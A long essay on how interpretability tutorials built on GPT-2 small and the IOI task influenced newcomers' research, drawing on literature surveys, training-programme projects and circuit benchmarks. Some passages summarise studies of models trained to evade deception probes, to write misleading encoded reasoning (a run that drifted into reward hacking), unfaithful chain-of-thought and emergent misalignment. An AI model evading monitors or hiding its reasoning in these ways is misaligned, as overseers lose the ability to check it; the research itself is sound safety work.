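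The most careful recent count of models comes from a neighbouring field. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers, published up to July 2025, on syntactic knowledge in transformer language models, and found 54 different models. With each model counted once per paper, BERT accounted for 30% of the results, and the four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, and the BERT variants RoBERTa and mBERT) for 62%.

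Those percentages set a rough upper limit on the effective number of models. The shares are least concentrated if the three models ranked after BERT have equal shares and the other 50 split the remainder equally. The concentration index is then about 0.13, which corresponds to roughly eight effective models out of 54, so the real number must be about eight or lower.

BERT's share also depends on what is counted. The 337 papers contained 609 uses of a model. If BERT's 30% is a share of those uses, BERT appeared in about 183 papers, more than half of them.

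Researchers can evidently concentrate on one early, freely available model without a GPT-2 notebook to guide them, and much of this work predates the 2022 tutorials. But we can't use the review to estimate how much research uses GPT-2 small, because it groups each model's sizes together and covers only papers about syntax.

Graichen and colleagues classed 140 of the papers as mechanistic, using a broad definition that covers any study of a model's internal dynamics, and found more than 80 methods among them. Only 19% of studies intervened on a model, so activation patching, which is one kind of intervention, can't have dominated this literature.

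*Modelpedia* (2026) also counts models, but it covers a much wider range of research than interpretability. It catalogues 1,026 findings about AI models, which a language model extracted from papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Among language models, the Llama, GPT and Mistral families appeared most often. "GPT" here includes closed models such as GPT-4o, so a high count for the family is weak evidence of how often researchers studied GPT-2. The catalogue does suggest that researchers who study the behaviour of existing models have considerable interest in newer ones.

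In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) counted topics by having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explaining or interpreting machine learning models. The papers came from six recent editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the field's three main conferences. On average, 19% of the papers were primarily about mechanistic interpretability and 31% about concept-based explanations, an overlapping category that includes sparse autoencoders.

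The share for mechanistic interpretability varied from 8% at ICML 2023 to 30% at ICLR 2025. That change is large enough to alter what a typical paper in the area looks like, but none of the 20 questions covered which language model or task a paper used. The answers are also only roughly reliable. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of them by hand and agreed with 22, but with so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 70%.

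A third kind of survey covers a single method. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) classifies 276 interpretability papers by how they use chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. In 20 papers (7.2%) this reasoning was the whole explanation, and in another 81 (29.3%) it was one component. GPT-2 small is too weak to write useful reasoning, so the 20 papers must have studied more capable models. The other 81 may not have, because a paper could study GPT-2 small and use a stronger model to reason about the results.

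*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) comes closer to counting papers by method. A table in its appendix tags each paper with the part of the model it examined, how it located that part and how it changed the model's behaviour. Where a paper used several methods, the table tags only the primary one, so a study that trained an SAE and then checked it with patching could be missing from a count of patching papers. The table has no column for the model studied. The search terms included "Sparse Autoencoder", "Neuron" and "Circuit", which would inflate the counts for those subjects.

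Narrative surveys show which methods a field uses better than how much it uses each one. Barez and colleagues cover methods up to mid-2026 and describe six research orientations, from attempts to fully explain a model's computation to models that interpret themselves. Their survey has a section or chapter on each of SAEs, circuits, probes, steering and the study of training. But a method used in three papers can get as many pages as one used in three hundred, so a survey can cover many methods even if most of the research uses only a few.

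### Workshops and a small sample

The papers accepted at the field's own workshops seem like the natural ones to count directly. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno proposed the 2026 ICML workshop as the third in a series, after one at ICML 2024 and one at NeurIPS 2025 that drew more than 600 people. There seems to be no published breakdown of accepted papers by model, task or method for any of the three.

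Someone could count the models used in published papers, but they would have to open each paper and record every model, because titles don't always name them. NEMI (2025), a regional workshop in New England, lists its accepted work by title and presenter. "Does FLUX Know What It's Writing?" names its model, while "Filter Heads in Transformer LMs" could be about any language model. Published proceedings, such as *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (edited by Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), would make counting easier, but that workshop covers the interpretation of language models in general.

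*Unboxing the Black Box* includes a table of 11 milestones in mechanistic interpretability from 2020 to 2023, which names the model used in ten of them. Two used GPT-2 small. One was "Interpretability in the Wild", listed as introducing path patching, and the other introduced ACDC, a method that automates the search for circuits. A third used GPT-2 without a stated size. Four used toy models or other small transformers, and the remaining three used, respectively, an image model, Pythia, and two older language models, including a relative of BERT.

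The list has about 4.2 effective models if the four toy and small models count as one category, and 8.3 if they count separately. GPT-2 small doesn't dominate the list under either count. But three of the list's five milestones in circuit discovery used some version of GPT-2, much as the easy circuit problems on Nanda's list leaned towards the IOI paper. The list has only ten papers, which two reviewers picked for their importance, so it can't establish that the field shows the same pattern, and it doesn't cover work after 2023.

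*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026) uses sparse features to study GPT-2 small on IOI. This is the same model and task as the original circuit from more than three years earlier, but the method is newer. A single paper can't show how many other researchers still work on this combination.

### What the counts miss

These counts all depend on which papers were sampled. In the literature search for *Unboxing the Black Box*, a broad search term brought in unrelated research, because biologists and engineers also write about mechanisms. One result combined machine learning with a mechanistic model of a brain cancer. A narrow term missed relevant papers that didn't contain the word "mechanistic".

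The Web of Science database listed 23 publications for 2024 under "mechanistic interpretability", but the growth figures above imply about 27 papers that year at just three venues. A count of models based on the database could therefore be accurate for its 23 papers but not for the field as a whole.

Databases also leave out blog and forum posts, where researchers have published much of their work in mechanistic interpretability. Graichen and colleagues excluded blog posts and student theses because their findings often appear later in peer-reviewed papers. That is reasonable for a review of what is known about syntax, but it would be a serious omission in a study of newcomers, whose first projects may never become papers. If those projects relied on GPT-2 small more than published papers did, counts of papers would understate the concentration among beginners.

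Reviews have a different bias because reviewers choose work they consider important. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) usefully records the technique and model scale for each source it reviews, but its selection rules gave priority to high-impact research on modern transformers. The survey of 184 papers has a similar problem because it took its sample from another review's citations. A famous paper on the IOI circuit will appear in nearly every such sample, but a student's replication of it or an obscure study of an unusual model probably won't. It is hard to tell whether the errors overall make published research look more or less concentrated than it is.

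Combining workshop and conference papers can count the same work twice. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's notice to prospective authors, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, invited papers already accepted at the main ICML conference and papers under review at NeurIPS. Anyone counting papers across all three venues would first have to match titles and authors, and titles sometimes change between versions.

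The largest gap is between authors in general and newcomers, because the share of papers using a model can differ greatly between the two. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a field publishes 100 papers in a year. Newcomers write 20 of them and use GPT-2 small in 15, while experienced researchers write the other 80 and use it in 10. GPT-2 small then appears in 25% of all papers but 75% of newcomers' papers. The reverse could also happen, with experienced researchers testing new methods on the IOI circuit while newcomers work on Qwen3.

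None of the surveys separates newcomers from other researchers. Doing so would require either publication histories, to find each author's first interpretability paper, or lists of projects from programmes that train newcomers.

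## What newcomers went on to study

Training programmes have published descriptions of some newcomers' projects, and hardly any mention GPT-2 small or IOI. This is evidence against the idea that people kept using the model and task they had practised on. But these programmes are selective and most supply mentors, so their projects are weak evidence of what people did after learning from the same notebooks on their own.

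It isn't always clear who was a newcomer, either. ARENA counted eight alignment researchers among the 28 people in its spring 2025 cohort, and four participants who had already published work on AI safety. Of the 26 who completed ARENA 8.0 in mid-2026, eight had worked or done research in AI safety before. On arrival, participants rated their own skill in mechanistic interpretability at an average of 3.4 out of 10 in the first cohort and 3.7 in the second, so most were probably new to interpretability, even if they weren't all new to AI safety.

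### ARENA capstones

ARENA participants finish with a capstone, a short research project on a subject they choose. They start it within weeks of the interpretability exercises and still have the code, so if practice steers people towards a particular model and task, the effect should be strong in the capstones.

O'Rourke and McDougall described four capstones in their report on ARENA 2.0, which ran in May and June 2023. Two other capstones have their own public write-ups. Kutasov and Steinberg studied a model trained on chess games in *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*. Baroni and Baker (2025) tried to train a model whose written reasoning would mislead anyone else who read it in *ARENA 6.0 Capstone*.

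| Capstone | Cohort | Model | Task or data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goals in a maze solver | 2.0 | Maze-solving network | Mazes | Locating the cause inside the network |
| Information flow | 2.0 | Unnamed language models | Long prompts | Tracing how positions in the text store and combine information |
| Persona attacks | 2.0 | GPT-4, Claude 2, Vicuna 33B | Harmful requests | Automated prompting |
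| Truthfulness | 2.0 | GPT-2 XL | TruthfulQA questions | Probing for "truth directions" |
| Check in chess | Unclear | ChessGPT | Chess games | SAEs |
| Encoded reasoning | 6.0 | Qwen3-4B | School maths problems | Reinforcement learning |

None of the six papers was about IOI, and none of the five with a known model used GPT-2 small, though one used the much larger GPT-2 XL. Four looked inside a model: one with SAEs, one with probes, and two by tracing where the model keeps or combines information. Activation patching suits this kind of tracing, so those two may well have used it. The other two studied only the models' written output.

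The information-flow project had the closest link to the IOI paper, because its mentor, Alex Variengien, co-wrote that paper. But the participants studied how models gather relevant information from long prompts, which is a different problem from choosing between two names.

Six projects are too few to show much. The model is known for three of the four capstones from 2023. Even if half of that cohort's capstones had used GPT-2 small, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none of three picked at random did. But O'Rourke and McDougall chose projects they found particularly impressive rather than picking at random, and a capstone that stayed close to the exercises might well have impressed them less.

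The table includes at most two capstones from ARENA's six programmes between early 2024 and mid-2026. Those programmes had 154 participants, who would have produced nearly 40 capstones even in teams of four. After the autumn 2024 programme, ARENA linked to two capstones without describing either. Its reports on the four cohorts of 2025 and 2026 give detailed scores for enjoyment, teaching and the office, but don't list the projects. It's therefore impossible to tell whether capstones changed after ARENA added new methods to its exercises.

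Some evidence suggests that the programme itself pointed people towards IOI. When ARENA invited applications for its January 2026 programme, it offered its exercises on replicating the IOI paper as sample material. As an example of a capstone, it suggested applying the same method to other circuits or improving path patching. Someone who followed the first suggestion would have changed the task but perhaps not the model or the method. It is unknown how many people did so.

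O'Rourke and McDougall also thought that teaching materials influenced newcomers' choice of field. They attributed part of interpretability's popularity with new researchers to the amount of educational material about it, including ARENA's own. They thought interpretability had taken up too much of the 2023 course, and planned to use the capstones to steer people towards other subjects, such as adversarial training. They had written the material and watched participants use it, but they had no comparison group. Their account also doesn't show that people who chose interpretability then stuck to GPT-2 small.

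Participants' favourite parts of the course give a rough idea of how far interpretability still dominated their interests. In the four cohorts of 2025 and 2026, 40 of 110 people chose the interpretability week, so most preferred something else. The share was 8 of 28 in spring 2025, 8 of 27 in ARENA 6.0 that autumn, 15 of 29 in ARENA 7.0 and 9 of 26 in ARENA 8.0, with no clear trend. One participant in the last cohort asked whether the course should put less emphasis on interpretability, given the industry's changing priorities.

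### Projects at SPAR and MATS

SPAR, another mentorship programme, listed 137 projects for its spring 2026 round. Mentors proposed the projects, and applicants chose which to apply for. Nineteen (14%) are tagged "Mechanistic interpretability" and six more "Developmental interpretability", which usually means the study of how a model's internals change during training.

The tags are only a rough guide. Two of the six "developmental" projects are about making a model's calculations reproducible, which has little to do with interpretability. At least four projects with neither tag do work with model internals, including two that plan to use steering vectors to make models' written reasoning easier to monitor. Dropping the first two and adding these four gives 27 projects, or about a fifth of the list.

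None of the 19 summaries tagged as mechanistic interpretability mentions GPT-2, IOI or activation patching. Sorted by the main method each one mentions, they look like this:

| Main method | Projects |
|---|---|
| Probes | 4 |
| Sparse features, or circuits built from them | 4 |
| Steering and related interventions | 2 |
| Other or unspecified | 9 |

Twelve of the 19 projects are mainly about unwanted or hard-to-monitor behaviour, such as deception, scheming, hidden reasoning and poisoned training data. The other seven are about building tools or understanding models in general. One of these is a study of one-layer networks, which is close to what Nanda recommended to beginners in 2023. Two projects would have AI agents read a circuit and explain it, so that people no longer have to trace each component by hand.

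The list is good evidence that the questions had changed but much weaker evidence about the models, because the summaries are only a few sentences long and none of the 19 names a particular model. A project on a new kind of SAE for reasoning models can't use GPT-2 small for its final experiments, but a project on a gradient-based attribution method could easily begin with it.

MATS lists papers instead of proposals, which gives a better view of what people actually did. Its winter 2025 cohort had about 80 fellows and 40 mentors. Here are 14 of the papers that fellows worked on, sorted by subject:

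| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| What a model's written reasoning reveals or hides | 4 |
| Model internals | 3 |
| Effects of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | 3 |
| Control and oversight of AI systems | 3 |
| Companies' safety practices | 1 |

None of the 14 papers is about GPT-2 or IOI. The models they study include GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and members of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. One paper, "Diff Mining", uses logit differences, as the early tutorials did, but it compares a fine-tuned model with the original on the same text rather than comparing two answers from one model. The words whose scores change most indicate what the fine-tuning taught the model, so the researchers don't have to examine its internals.

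This variety partly reflects MATS's decision to reduce the share of interpretability in this cohort and increase the share of evaluations, oversight and control. MATS had many mentors to choose from. 87 had applied, together asking for 223 fellows, nearly three times as many as it accepted. An independent advisory board helped select the mentors. If the same fellows had applied a year earlier, more of them might have ended up in interpretability, even with the same interests.

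Six of the fellows credited on these papers were SPAR mentors a year later, and four of them proposed projects on the same subject as their earlier paper or a closely related one. Rohan Gupta, for example, studied whether models can learn to evade probes and then offered a project on how well models can hide their thoughts from probes. Wen Xing went from one study of disguised reasoning to another. Rohan Subramani moved from emergency shutdown methods to the risks of AI agents that keep learning after release.

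Six people are a tiny sample, and those who become mentors are more likely than most to have found a subject they want to keep studying. Still, the pattern supports one part of the worry about tutorials, that an early project can shape later work. These early projects, however, were about current models and open questions, and the fellows continued to work on a question rather than a practice model. They may now pass that question on to the newcomers they mentor.

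### Four projects that used other models and methods

Baroni and Baker's capstone is the best-documented case of people trying something unfamiliar. They wanted a "model organism" of encoded reasoning, a model deliberately trained to show the problem so that others could study it. In encoded reasoning, a model's chain of thought conveys one thing to the model and another to its readers, so safety plans that rely on reading it fail.

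They started with Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, to try to make it keep answering correctly while its written steps led judge models to the wrong answer. This failed because the model earned rewards in unintended ways, and earned the intended reward too rarely to learn much. Five days was also too short, and this was their first major exposure to reinforcement learning.

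Two people who had just completed a course that included IOI chose a model over 30 times the size of GPT-2 small and a method that was new to them. Their project failed. A capstone on a familiar circuit would have been far more likely to produce a result in five days, so a newcomer who needs something to show an employer has good reason to choose a familiar circuit.

Kutasov and Steinberg also had five days, but they stayed closer to existing work. Adam Karvonen and colleagues had trained SAEs on activations from the sixth of eight layers in models that play chess and Othello, and found features that matched several facts about the board almost perfectly. Kutasov and Steinberg used the chess model to study the features that represent check, when a player's king is under attack. Karvonen helped them with early debugging, and they warned readers that bugs might remain.

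Features are easier to verify in chess than in ordinary text. The rules determine whether a king is in check, so a researcher can compare a feature with the right answer in every position, whereas people have to judge each example for a feature that seems to stand for "formal writing". The project departed from the early tutorials in its model, task and method, although ChessGPT is also a small transformer and has its own peculiarities.

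The next two projects, from the MATS list, are examples of what junior researchers did with mentors. MATS doesn't give the fellows' previous experience, so some may not have been beginners.

In "Neural Chameleons", Max McGuinness and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to evade probes. They fine-tuned models to evade probes for harmless concepts, such as HTML or a particular language, whenever the prompt included a warning that someone was probing for that concept. When the researchers changed the concept in the warning to "deception", the models also evaded deception probes, which had not been used in training. They did so even when the researchers trained those probes on the models after the fine-tuning.

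The evasion worked on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The researchers then examined a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and found that it shifted its activations into a small region where the probes no longer worked. Combining probes or using more complex ones made evasion harder but didn't prevent it. Linear probes are one of the standard methods that newcomers learn, and this project studied when they fail. Someone who had only used probes on GPT-2 small would have had little reason to study this, because that model can't follow a warning about being probed.

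"Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful" has Nanda and two MATS fellows, Iván Arcuschin Moreno and Jett Janiak, among its authors. The researchers asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", each in a separate conversation. Sometimes a model answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time, though at least one argument had to be wrong. The researchers found preliminary evidence that the models had leaned towards yes or no first and then justified that answer.

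The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it reasoned before answering. The researchers didn't need access to the models' internals, so they could include commercial models that TransformerLens can't load.

The main source of evidence about beginners in Nanda's stream is his own account. He reports that five of his eight scholars in MATS 8.0 (summer 2025) started with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability. By the middle of the programme, some of them had helped explain emergent misalignment, and others had explored new ways to interpret reasoning models.

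A team that included Daniel Tan, a fellow in the previous MATS cohort, had recently discovered emergent misalignment. The team fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by giving malicious advice. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. Nanda's scholars began work within months of the finding, when no course yet had exercises on it.

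Some of his earlier scholars wrote what he describes as the first paper on transcoders, nine months before Anthropic's well-known work. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. Here too, junior researchers used a method before there was a standard tutorial for it. These cases refute the strong claim that learning from the early materials confined everyone to the methods they taught, but they can't show how common such projects were.

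### Who is missing from these records

The programmes filter people before they choose a project. ARENA 8.0 received 571 applications, tested applicants' coding and interviewed them, and ended with 26 people. ARENA says it is not a true entry-level programme. People who get through this process are probably better than average at picking up an unfamiliar model or method, so they are the newcomers a narrow tutorial would be least likely to hold back.

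Nanda's selection process could affect the topics directly. Applicants spend 12 to 20 hours on an interpretability problem and send him the results. They can choose any topic, but he provides a long list of suggestions and has said he is more excited by work that matches his interests. By August 2025 he had become fairly pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering models, the tradition the IOI paper belongs to. An applicant who submitted another small circuit analysis would probably have been at a disadvantage. His cohorts could therefore have become more varied even if the typical applicant had not changed.

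Mentors in a programme often choose or narrow the research question, and they can supply computing power and debug unfamiliar code. Without that supervision, a fellow who works on Gemma might have gone back to GPT-2 small. Tutorials would still have a role, since they would matter most to people who had nobody to ask.

Follow-up surveys also miss people. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 replied, or 46%. Of those, 78% were doing alignment research or working in the area. The response rate implies about 157 alumni in all, so the true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if nobody who didn't reply had stayed in the field, to about 90%, if all of them had. The survey also covers alignment work as a whole, so it can't show whether anyone had moved on from their first model or method.

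People who worked through a notebook and then stopped usually leave no record. Some who worked alone published something, but often without saying how experienced they were. *Sparse Autoencoder* is a learner's project that trains SAEs on GPT-2 small, and its author describes it as a reimplementation and "not novel research". The aim was to understand the method by building it, and GPT-2 small is a sensible choice for that, although applying a newer method to the usual model is also the pattern that critics of the tutorials would expect.

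By contrast, *Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks*, a project on the website of an MIT deep learning course, used TransformerLens, as the early tutorials did, but trained SAEs on a model of the board game Othello. For comparison, the students repeated earlier work on a Pythia language model with 70 million parameters, even smaller than GPT-2 small. Using the standard library evidently didn't commit them to the standard model. One project of each kind isn't enough to tell how common each kind was.

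Entries to interpretability hackathons might fill part of this gap. Entrants usually have a weekend, many have no mentor, and organisers can collect every entry, including the weak ones. The entries from 2022 and 2023 would be especially useful, because those entrants had only the early materials. Nobody seems to have sorted these entries by model and task, or recorded which entrants were new to the field. ARENA 8.0 also held a hackathon, but ARENA gives no list of what participants made.

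Leaving out newcomers whose projects never became public could make a majority choice look like a minority one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 newcomers each do one project. Ten of the 100 with mentors use GPT-2 small, as do 720 of the 900 who work alone, so the true share is 73%. If all the mentored projects become public but only 50 of the solo ones do, 40 of them on GPT-2 small, then the public share is 50 out of 150, or 33%. Anyone counting public projects would conclude that most newcomers had moved on from GPT-2 small.

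## Other reasons for using the same model and task

Even if most newcomers who worked alone used GPT-2 small and IOI, tutorials may not have been the reason. Small models take little compute to run, a published circuit is a useful test for a new method, and mentors and employers have their own preferences. These explanations make different predictions. Limited compute is a reason to choose a small model, but it doesn't explain the choice of IOI. The need to test new methods is a reason to choose IOI, and it applies to experienced researchers as much as to beginners.

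### Memory and running time

To run a model quickly, a graphics processor has to hold the model's weights in memory. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, GPT-2 small needs about 0.25 GB:

124 million × 2 bytes ≈ 0.25 GB

A model with 2 billion parameters needs 4 GB of memory and one with 70 billion needs 140 GB, before counting activations. Well-equipped laboratories use processors that hold 80 GB each, so a 70-billion-parameter model takes at least two. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that the engineering becomes much harder for models larger than that, because researchers have to split them across several machines.

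Running time can be a tighter limit than memory. Circuit researchers often test edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, and patching them one at a time takes one run of the model per edge. GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers of 25 heads, has about 2.2 million edges by the same count, and each run takes about 12 times as much computation, so testing every edge would take more than 800 times as much computation as in GPT-2 small.

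Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, patched every edge of a tiny four-layer model but decided that doing the same in GPT-2 small would take too much compute. GPT-2 small was near the upper limit of practical model size for this kind of work in 2023.

NDIF, the shared service for studying large models, removes most of the memory problem. A researcher writes an experiment with the nnsight library. The library records which activations to read, change and return, then sends this record to NDIF to run. NDIF already has the model loaded, makes the changes while the model runs, and returns only the requested values. For the largest models, such as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues spread the weights over many processors, which the researcher never has to manage. Many people can use one copy of a model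 at once because none of them can alter its weights.

The remote service NDIF offers little to someone studying GPT-2 small. Sending it an experiment adds a roughly constant delay whatever the model's size, while larger models take longer to load on one's own hardware. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, NDIF was faster only for models of about 3 billion parameters or more. It also hosts only a selection of models, and can't give access to closed ones such as GPT-4.

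Limited computing resources could easily explain why researchers used a small model, but they don't explain well why researchers chose this one. GPT-Neo and the smallest OPT model are about the same size, and the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 needs only 1 GB. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspected that engineering barriers partly explained why most papers still studied weak models after better ones came out. Their survey results are consistent with that view, but they would look the same if researchers had kept using weak models out of habit or because they had learned to use them in a tutorial.

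### How method papers passed IOI on

Anyone who invents an automatic way to find circuits has to show that it finds the right ones. Nobody knows for certain which components GPT-2 small uses for a task, so the best they can do is compare their results with a circuit that people have already worked out by hand. The most detailed of these was the IOI circuit.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC and compared the circuits it found, edge by edge, with what the paper called "canonical" circuits from earlier work. ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each component, it corrupts the incoming edges one by one and permanently removes any edge whose corruption changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit. Two of the canonical circuits,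 for the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, were in GPT-2 small, and the others were in smaller transformers. In Greater-Than, the model has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC beat two older methods on both GPT-2 small tasks.

Syed, Rager and Conmy wanted a faster method than ACDC, so they naturally compared the two on ACDC's own tasks. They used IOI, Greater-Than and a third task about Python documentation, and again treated the published circuits as correct. Their method, edge attribution patching, estimates what patching would do without actually doing it:

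estimated effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes as the activation changes. If an activation differs by 2 between the prompts and the gradient is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. The method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score every edge. Overall, it matched the published circuits better than ACDC did, although on the Python task its estimates agreed only weakly with real patching.

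Syed and colleagues recognised two problems with this kind of test. It works only for tasks that someone has already explained, so papers on new methods keep using old tasks. The circuits people find by hand also contain mistakes. The IOI circuit had failed the completeness test in the paper that introduced it, so a new method would score lower if it correctly found a missing component.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov mostly stopped checking their results against published circuits. They had noticed that edge attribution patching can miss an important edge if the gradient is near zero on the clean prompt, so their version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over five blends of the clean and corrupted prompts. They judged a circuit by its faithfulness, which means corrupting every edge outside it and checking whether the model still does the task. This test doesn't require a published circuit, so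 the original reason for using IOI no longer applied, but they kept using it.

Hanna and colleagues explained that they chose tasks GPT-2 small could manage because it was the model circuit researchers studied most. They deliberately included three tasks that others had studied and left out some that were too hard for the model. They tested six tasks, more than Syed and colleagues had, but only on GPT-2 small.

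### The benchmark that made IOI standard

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to give the field a common test. They compared methods on four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and ARC, which consists of school science questions. They chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and the other two because researchers hadn't. In a footnote, they warn that if everyone works on the same tasks, methods may improve only on those tasks.

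They chose the models to cover a range of sizes, families and abilities, and included GPT-2 small partly for its prominence in earlier research. These are the shares of questions each model got right when it generated its most likely answer:

| Model | IOI | Colour questions | Addition | Subtraction | ARC, easy | ARC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 6% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 3% |
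| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 37% | 29% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83% | 100% | 65% | 43% | 79% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71% | 92% | 96% | 88% | 93% | 79% |

GPT-2 small can do only one of the four tasks. There is little point in looking for a circuit for something a model can't do, so on this benchmark, choosing GPT-2 small means choosing IOI. The reverse isn't true, since all the other models can be tested on IOI too. (Llama's low score doesn't necessarily mean it mixed up the names, because any other continuation would count as wrong.)

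The benchmark has two tracks. One compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable, such as the digit carried in an addition. For the first track, Mueller and colleagues adapted the faithfulness test:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is a logit difference, and the "empty circuit" is the model with every component corrupted. They calculate this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, so that a method can't rank first because of a lucky choice of size. One overall score is the average distance from perfect faithfulness, where 0 is best.

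The BlackboxNLP workshop then ran a competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams submitted a total of eight methods to the circuit track. Every team tested IOI on GPT-2 small. Two added only IOI and the colour questions, both on Qwen-2.5, while the third covered nine of the 11 possible combinations of model and task.

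Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), who submitted one of the two smaller entries, describe these three combinations as "mandatory" in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. But the published rules, in BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), let teams enter any subset that included at least two models and a minimum number of tasks. The three combinations are also the only ones that use the two smallest models. Arad and colleagues note that teams may have left gaps because they were short of memory, time or access to processors before the deadline. People with limited resources can therefore still end up using GPT-2 small, even when a benchmark includes four models.

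The choice of model and task affects how much a new method can improve on existing ones. On GPT-2 small with IOI, several existing methods already had a distance of 0.03, against 0.75 for a random circuit, and the entries scored 0.02 or 0.03. By this measure there was almost nothing left to improve. On the hard science questions with Llama, the best method only got the distance down to 0.18.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE: Isolating Path Effects for Improving Latent Circuit Identification*, first checked their method by recovering the canonical IOI circuit. It then tied for the best distance in the competition on GPT-2 small, at 0.02. On Qwen-2.5, with the same task, it scored 0.57, not far from a random circuit's 0.72. Testing only on GPT-2 small would not have revealed this weakness.

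The only team to enter the other track submitted nothing for IOI and instead used arithmetic, colour questions and a task about cities, on Llama and Qwen. One team is very little evidence, but its choices fit the idea that IOI is popular mainly because of circuit research.

Researchers have also used the task for quite different aims. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) applies it to a model that isn't a transformer. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed nnsight and NDIF on a batch of 32 IOI prompts, with models of up to 66 billion parameters. The content of the prompts hardly matters in a speed test, and IOI was a familiar set. Neither case involves GPT-2 small, so researchers can keep using a task after moving to models other than the one it started on.

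For its 2026 reproducibility challenge, BlackboxNLP invited researchers to test whether a published method works on other models, on other tasks or with other tools, including NDIF. It explicitly welcomed negative results.

### A 2026 study that gives its reasons

Most papers that use IOI on GPT-2 small don't explain the choice at any length, but Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi do in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026). They wanted to know whether an SAE's features differ between the prompts a model gets right and those it gets wrong. They chose IOI because the model sometimes fails it, the one-word answers are easy to mark, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and they could compare their findings with earlier circuit research.

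They chose GPT-2 small so that the whole experiment, which took about 20 minutes, would run on a laptop. That still left a fairly wide choice of models, since the laptop's 36 GB of memory could hold the weights of a model dozens of times larger. Existing tools probably mattered as well. Another researcher had already trained SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small, a public website had labels for their features, and TransformerLens could load the model.

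On 300 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name 79.7% of the time. The feature that best distinguished failures from successes was labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only on the 45 prompts in which someone hands over "the keys", and the model failed 42 of these, compared with 19 of the other 255. These results don't establish that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys, or that such confusion disrupts its handling of the names.

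Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested that explanation, and their results didn't support it. Removing the feature from the model's activations slightly lowered accuracy on the "keys" prompts, from 6.7% to 4.4%. When they generated new sets of prompts with four other random seeds, a different feature ranked first each time. A simple classifier also predicted failures just as well from the raw activations as from the 100 best SAE features. The model still failed on 75% to 93% of the "keys" prompts in every set.

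These failure rates aren't comparable with the 99.3% success rate in the original IOI paper. Wang and colleagues only checked which of the two names had the higher score, while the 2026 study counted any first word other than the correct name as a failure. The model may often have continued with a word like "the" rather than the wrong name.

None of the researchers said they chose IOI because they had learned on it. This is some evidence for the other explanations, but people rarely give that sort of reason in a paper and may not be aware of it. They could also have learned from a tutorial that IOI met their conditions.

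### Mentors, laboratories and jobs

The methods described above came from a small group of people. Arthur Conmy co-wrote the IOI paper, the ACDC paper and the one on edge attribution patching. Several of the ACDC researchers did part of that work at Redwood Research, where most of the IOI researchers had worked. Hanna and Belinkov, who developed EAP-IG, also helped create MIB. When the same people build a series of methods, they already have code and results from their earlier work, and may keep a task for that reason alone.

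These researchers also had ties to the people who taught newcomers. Heimersheim, who wrote the 50-line tutorial, was one of the ACDC authors. Edge attribution patching grew out of a prototype that Syed, Rager and two others built at an ARENA hackathon, and the paper thanks McDougall for "a great introduction to interpretability". Syed and Rager proposed combining ACDC with attribution patching. Conmy then advised them to score edges instead of whole components, which worked better.

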